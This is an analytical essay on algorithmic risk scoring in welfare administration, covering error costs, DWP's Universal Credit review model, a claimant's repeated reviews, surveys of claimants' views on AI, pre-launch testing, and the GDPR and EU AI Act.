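Suppose refund software is wrong in 4 percent of cases, and each error costs the client six euros and is never corrected. The expected harm is 0.24 euros per case. Now suppose software that stops benefits is wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases. The office corrects 80 percent of these errors after 30 days, during which the client loses 20 euros a day, and each uncorrected error costs the client 3,000 euros. The expected harm is 5.40 euros per case, more than 20 times as much, even though the error rate is one-eighth as high.

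Agencies can easily overestimate $r$, because an error is reversible only if somebody notices and objects. Suppose an office wrongly stops 100 payments and restores any that the client challenges. Ten of the clients have severe anxiety, and two of them challenge the decision, as do 72 of the other 90. The office has reversed 74 of its 100 mistakes, but eight of the ten clients with severe anxiety never get their money back. If managers study only the successful challenges, they will see just two clients with severe anxiety among the 74.

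A decision that can be reversed can still do a lot of damage. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* describes how an anti-fraud scheme at HMRC, the British tax authority, wrongly stopped child benefit payments to 23,000 families because faulty data suggested they had emigrated. Short of experienced staff, HMRC had dropped a check against payroll tax records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. An office can restore the benefit and pay the arrears, but a family may have missed its rent in the meantime. The article does not mention AI, but a model given the same data would have had the same problem.

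How much harm a mistake does also depends on what the agency does with a tool's output. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to put applications for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, on hold when software flagged them as suspicious. According to an undated news report, *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, the DWP ended this as a routine practice after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. False flags then did less harm, even if the software produced just as many.

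A rule against using these tools where mistakes would be grave has a drawback in child protection, because mistakes there are grave with or without a score. Banning the score because it is sometimes wrong would make sense only if teams made fewer or less serious mistakes without it, and the Colorado trial suggests the opposite.

### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reported that the DWP was testing a model to help staff choose Universal Credit claims for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned the model could disadvantage some claimants.

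The department had told Parliament a month earlier that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two statements are compatible if staff choose the claims and a review is not a fraud investigation. The MP had also asked how many AI referrals staff upheld and how the rates differed between groups such as men and women, but the answer did not include these figures.

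These checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, can find that a claimant gets too much, too little, or the right amount, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP argues that reviews protect claimants, because overpayments can leave them in debt. By DWP's count, staff had looked at more than a million cases and stopped over £1 billion in incorrect payments.

A good model could reduce the total burden on claimants. Suppose 15 percent of randomly chosen claims are incorrect, compared with 25 percent of the claims a model picks out. To find 250 incorrect claims, staff would have to review about 1,667 random claims but only 1,000 chosen with the model. With the model, about 670 fewer people with correct claims would go through a review.

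However, using a model to select claims for review may also send the same people through reviews repeatedly. If DWP reviewed a random 10 percent of claims each year, a claimant would have a one in 1,000 chance of selection three years running. A model may choose the same claimant every year if her circumstances are unusual but legitimate, because her record looks just as unusual each time.

Repeated reviews can do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whom it calls Jane. Nothing indicates that a model selected her claim. DWP had learned from a work capability assessment in 2018 that she had previously attempted suicide. In August 2024, it began a review of her lodger's rent and the service charges on her flat, and it told her to repay nearly £2,000. DWP learned that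 distress from this review had led her to attempt suicide again. A watchdog later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the service charges.

DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it began another within three months of the first ending. It apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026. The review ended on 20 May, and DWP opened another on 12 November, again less than six months later. Jane had a severe panic attack. The department eventually promised her no further reviews.

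The department already had the information that made Jane's case complex, but the staff and systems that selected her claim either lacked it or did not act on it. Even simple software could have helped by enforcing the six-month gap. A model that ranks claims by their risk of error would not enforce the gap unless DWP added that rule.

Jane's experience can't show how a typical claimant feels about a review. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for what they call the first empirical study of the scheme. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch quotes a man who found the demands for evidence a serious strain. The group also claims that DWP already used some kind of automation to select people for these reviews.

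Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that an older DWP model, which looks for fraud in requests for advance payments, directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. Fairness analyses cited by Big Brother Watch found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in this model and several pilot tools. A disparity doesn't prove unfair treatment, because error rates may really differ between groups. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department weighs the statistics alongside other factors when it judges whether a disparity amounts to a risk of discrimination.

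Amsterdam tried a similar arrangement with Smart Check, a tool that gave welfare applications a risk score and passed the high-risk ones to staff for closer examination. Staff made the final decisions there too, but by then the flagged applicants were already under suspicion. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the tool disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended the tool.

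Hiding the score from caseworkers helps only partly. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by another campaign group, found that the staff who reviewed cases referred by one DWP algorithm did not see the risk score. But if every case on a caseworker's list comes from a fraud algorithm, she knows that all of them were flagged as suspicious. If the agency mixed in randomly chosen claims without telling her which they were, she would have less reason to assume that something was wrong.

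### Wide use with an easy route to a person

An agency could also use tools in both simple and complex work, and let any client or caseworker move a case to full human assessment. This option has the strongest support from the Colorado trial, where teams saw a score in every kind of case and could ignore it. It also allows for cases that only seem simple at first, because they can move to full assessment as soon as someone discovers a complication.

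The weakness of this approach is that someone has to notice the problem and then act on it. A client with severe anxiety may be the least likely to phone and ask for an assessment. A caseworker may notice the problem but avoid referring the case because of targets or fear of blame. Sweden had a formal route for exceptions, but caseworkers had to persuade a special group that rarely agreed.

The route also needs enough staff. In the example with 9,000 cases, the 1,125 full assessments would take about 1,690 hours a year, roughly the workload of one full-time caseworker. With only 1,000 hours, the office could complete 667 assessments, leaving 458 people still waiting at the end of the year. Caseworkers will soon notice the queue and may stop referring people they are unsure about. The office could then mistake the drop in referrals for a fall in complex cases.

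An easy route to full assessment would let the caseworker refer a client without writing a justification or asking a manager, and let the client request one by phone, on paper or through someone else. The agency would also have to send some cases to full assessment at random. Otherwise it would learn only about complications that someone had reported, and couldn't estimate how many it was missing.

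Wide use with such a route seems the best of the three rules, provided the agency pays for the assessments. If it doesn't, this rule gives clients little protection, and the agency would do better to limit its tools to uses where an unnoticed mistake does little harm.

### What benefit recipients want

Caseworkers' preferences are weak evidence of what their clients prefer. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the US and the UK, including many who received benefits. In the first two of their three studies, participants chose between a public servant and a faster AI program that wrongly rejected more applications. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

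| | US, 987 people | UK, 1,462 people |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time with a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' error when guessing claimants' answers | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |

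The gap of about six points is modest, but it appeared in both countries. UK non-claimants misjudged claimants' views even though Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. UK claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost correctly on average. An agency that relies on a general opinion poll, or on its staff's idea of what claimants want, could therefore overestimate how willing claimants are to accept AI.

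In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave accuracy nearly the same weight. This weakens the argument that claimants will welcome automation because it is quick. It also suggests that their greater distrust of AI isn't only about its mistakes, although the survey didn't establish what else concerned them.

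Some UK participants were also told that claimants could appeal to a human. They believed this, but it didn't significantly change whether they preferred the AI. That is discouraging for an agency that hopes a right of appeal will make automation acceptable. But an appeal comes after a rejection, and the survey didn't test the effect of an easy way to reach a caseworker before the decision. The survey also asked about AI that replaces the public servant, so claimants may be less worried about a tool that only advises one.

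### Checks before launch

Before an agency uses the tool on anyone, it can estimate how many cases on a simple track are actually complex. Experienced caseworkers could review a random sample of the files labelled simple, without seeing the tool's output. They would also have to talk to some of the clients, because a file may not show what makes a case complex.

Suppose they examine 300 cases and find complications in 15. The best estimate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8 percent, or roughly 270 to 730 of the 9,000 cases. If they find none, the true share could still be about 1 percent, which is 90 people a year. The real numbers could be higher if the reviewers miss some complications.

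The next check is to run the tool alongside normal work. It produces a recommendation in every case, but nobody sees it until the caseworker has recorded her decision. This gives the agency a record of unaided decisions, which most offices lack. It can also reveal technical faults such as the one that put wrong scores on screens in Allegheny County. Senior staff would then examine the cases where the recommendation and the decision differed, along with a random sample where they matched, in case both were wrong.

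Silent running also has a problem for a tool like the Universal Credit model, because DWP learns whether a claim was incorrect only if someone reviews it. If staff review only the claims they already find suspicious, they can't tell how many errors the model would have found elsewhere. They would need to review some randomly chosen claims and some that only the model had flagged.

Silent running, in which caseworkers don't see the recommendations, can't show how they would respond to them. That takes a trial that randomly assigns who sees the recommendations. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report a randomised trial with staff who decide benefit cases, and conclude that tools have to be evaluated in the setting where people will use them. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) found that DWP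 already pilots innovations before expanding them, but could apply good practice more consistently.

During the trial, caseworkers should record why they override the tool. A short list of reasons is enough: a new fact about the client, an error in the data, a legal requirement, the client's refusal, or a general judgement. In Sweden, such reasons helped separate sound overrides from poor ones.

If only overrides require an explanation, busy caseworkers have an incentive to agree with the tool. The software could instead require a reason for a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the recommendation. Caseworkers should also be able to choose "learned something from the client" without giving details, to keep sensitive information out of the file.

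### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether the decision is simple or complex, but there are exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

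Having a caseworker sign the decision may not be enough to avoid this rule. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

The same reasoning can apply to a risk score used in a public office. Austria's high administrative court applied it to the profiling of jobseekers later that month, although the system was eventually allowed because caseworkers could depart from the calculated value. An agency whose caseworkers override profiles as rarely as Poland's would find it harder to show that the profile wasn't decisive, even if they had considered each profile and agreed with it.

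Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended law, it matters whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. For the Universal Credit test, much may depend on whether staff choose which claims to review or just work through the model's list. It also matters whether selection for a review counts as a decision with a significant effect, and Jane's experience is a reason to think it can.

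The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A system that only does preparatory work is sometimes exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it automatically evaluates things such as a person's finances, health or reliability.

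Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker who is allowed to override a tool, but must first spend half an hour persuading another department, arguably lacks the authority and the support.

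Agencies do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. For AI used in areas such as access to essential services, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

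Public authorities may have even longer to bring some tools already in use into line with the EU AI Act. As passed in 2024, the Act gave them until August 2030 for existing high-risk systems, unless a significant design change triggered the duties sooner. Until the new duties begin, Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, remains the main EU rule on how much a caseworker must contribute to an automated decision.
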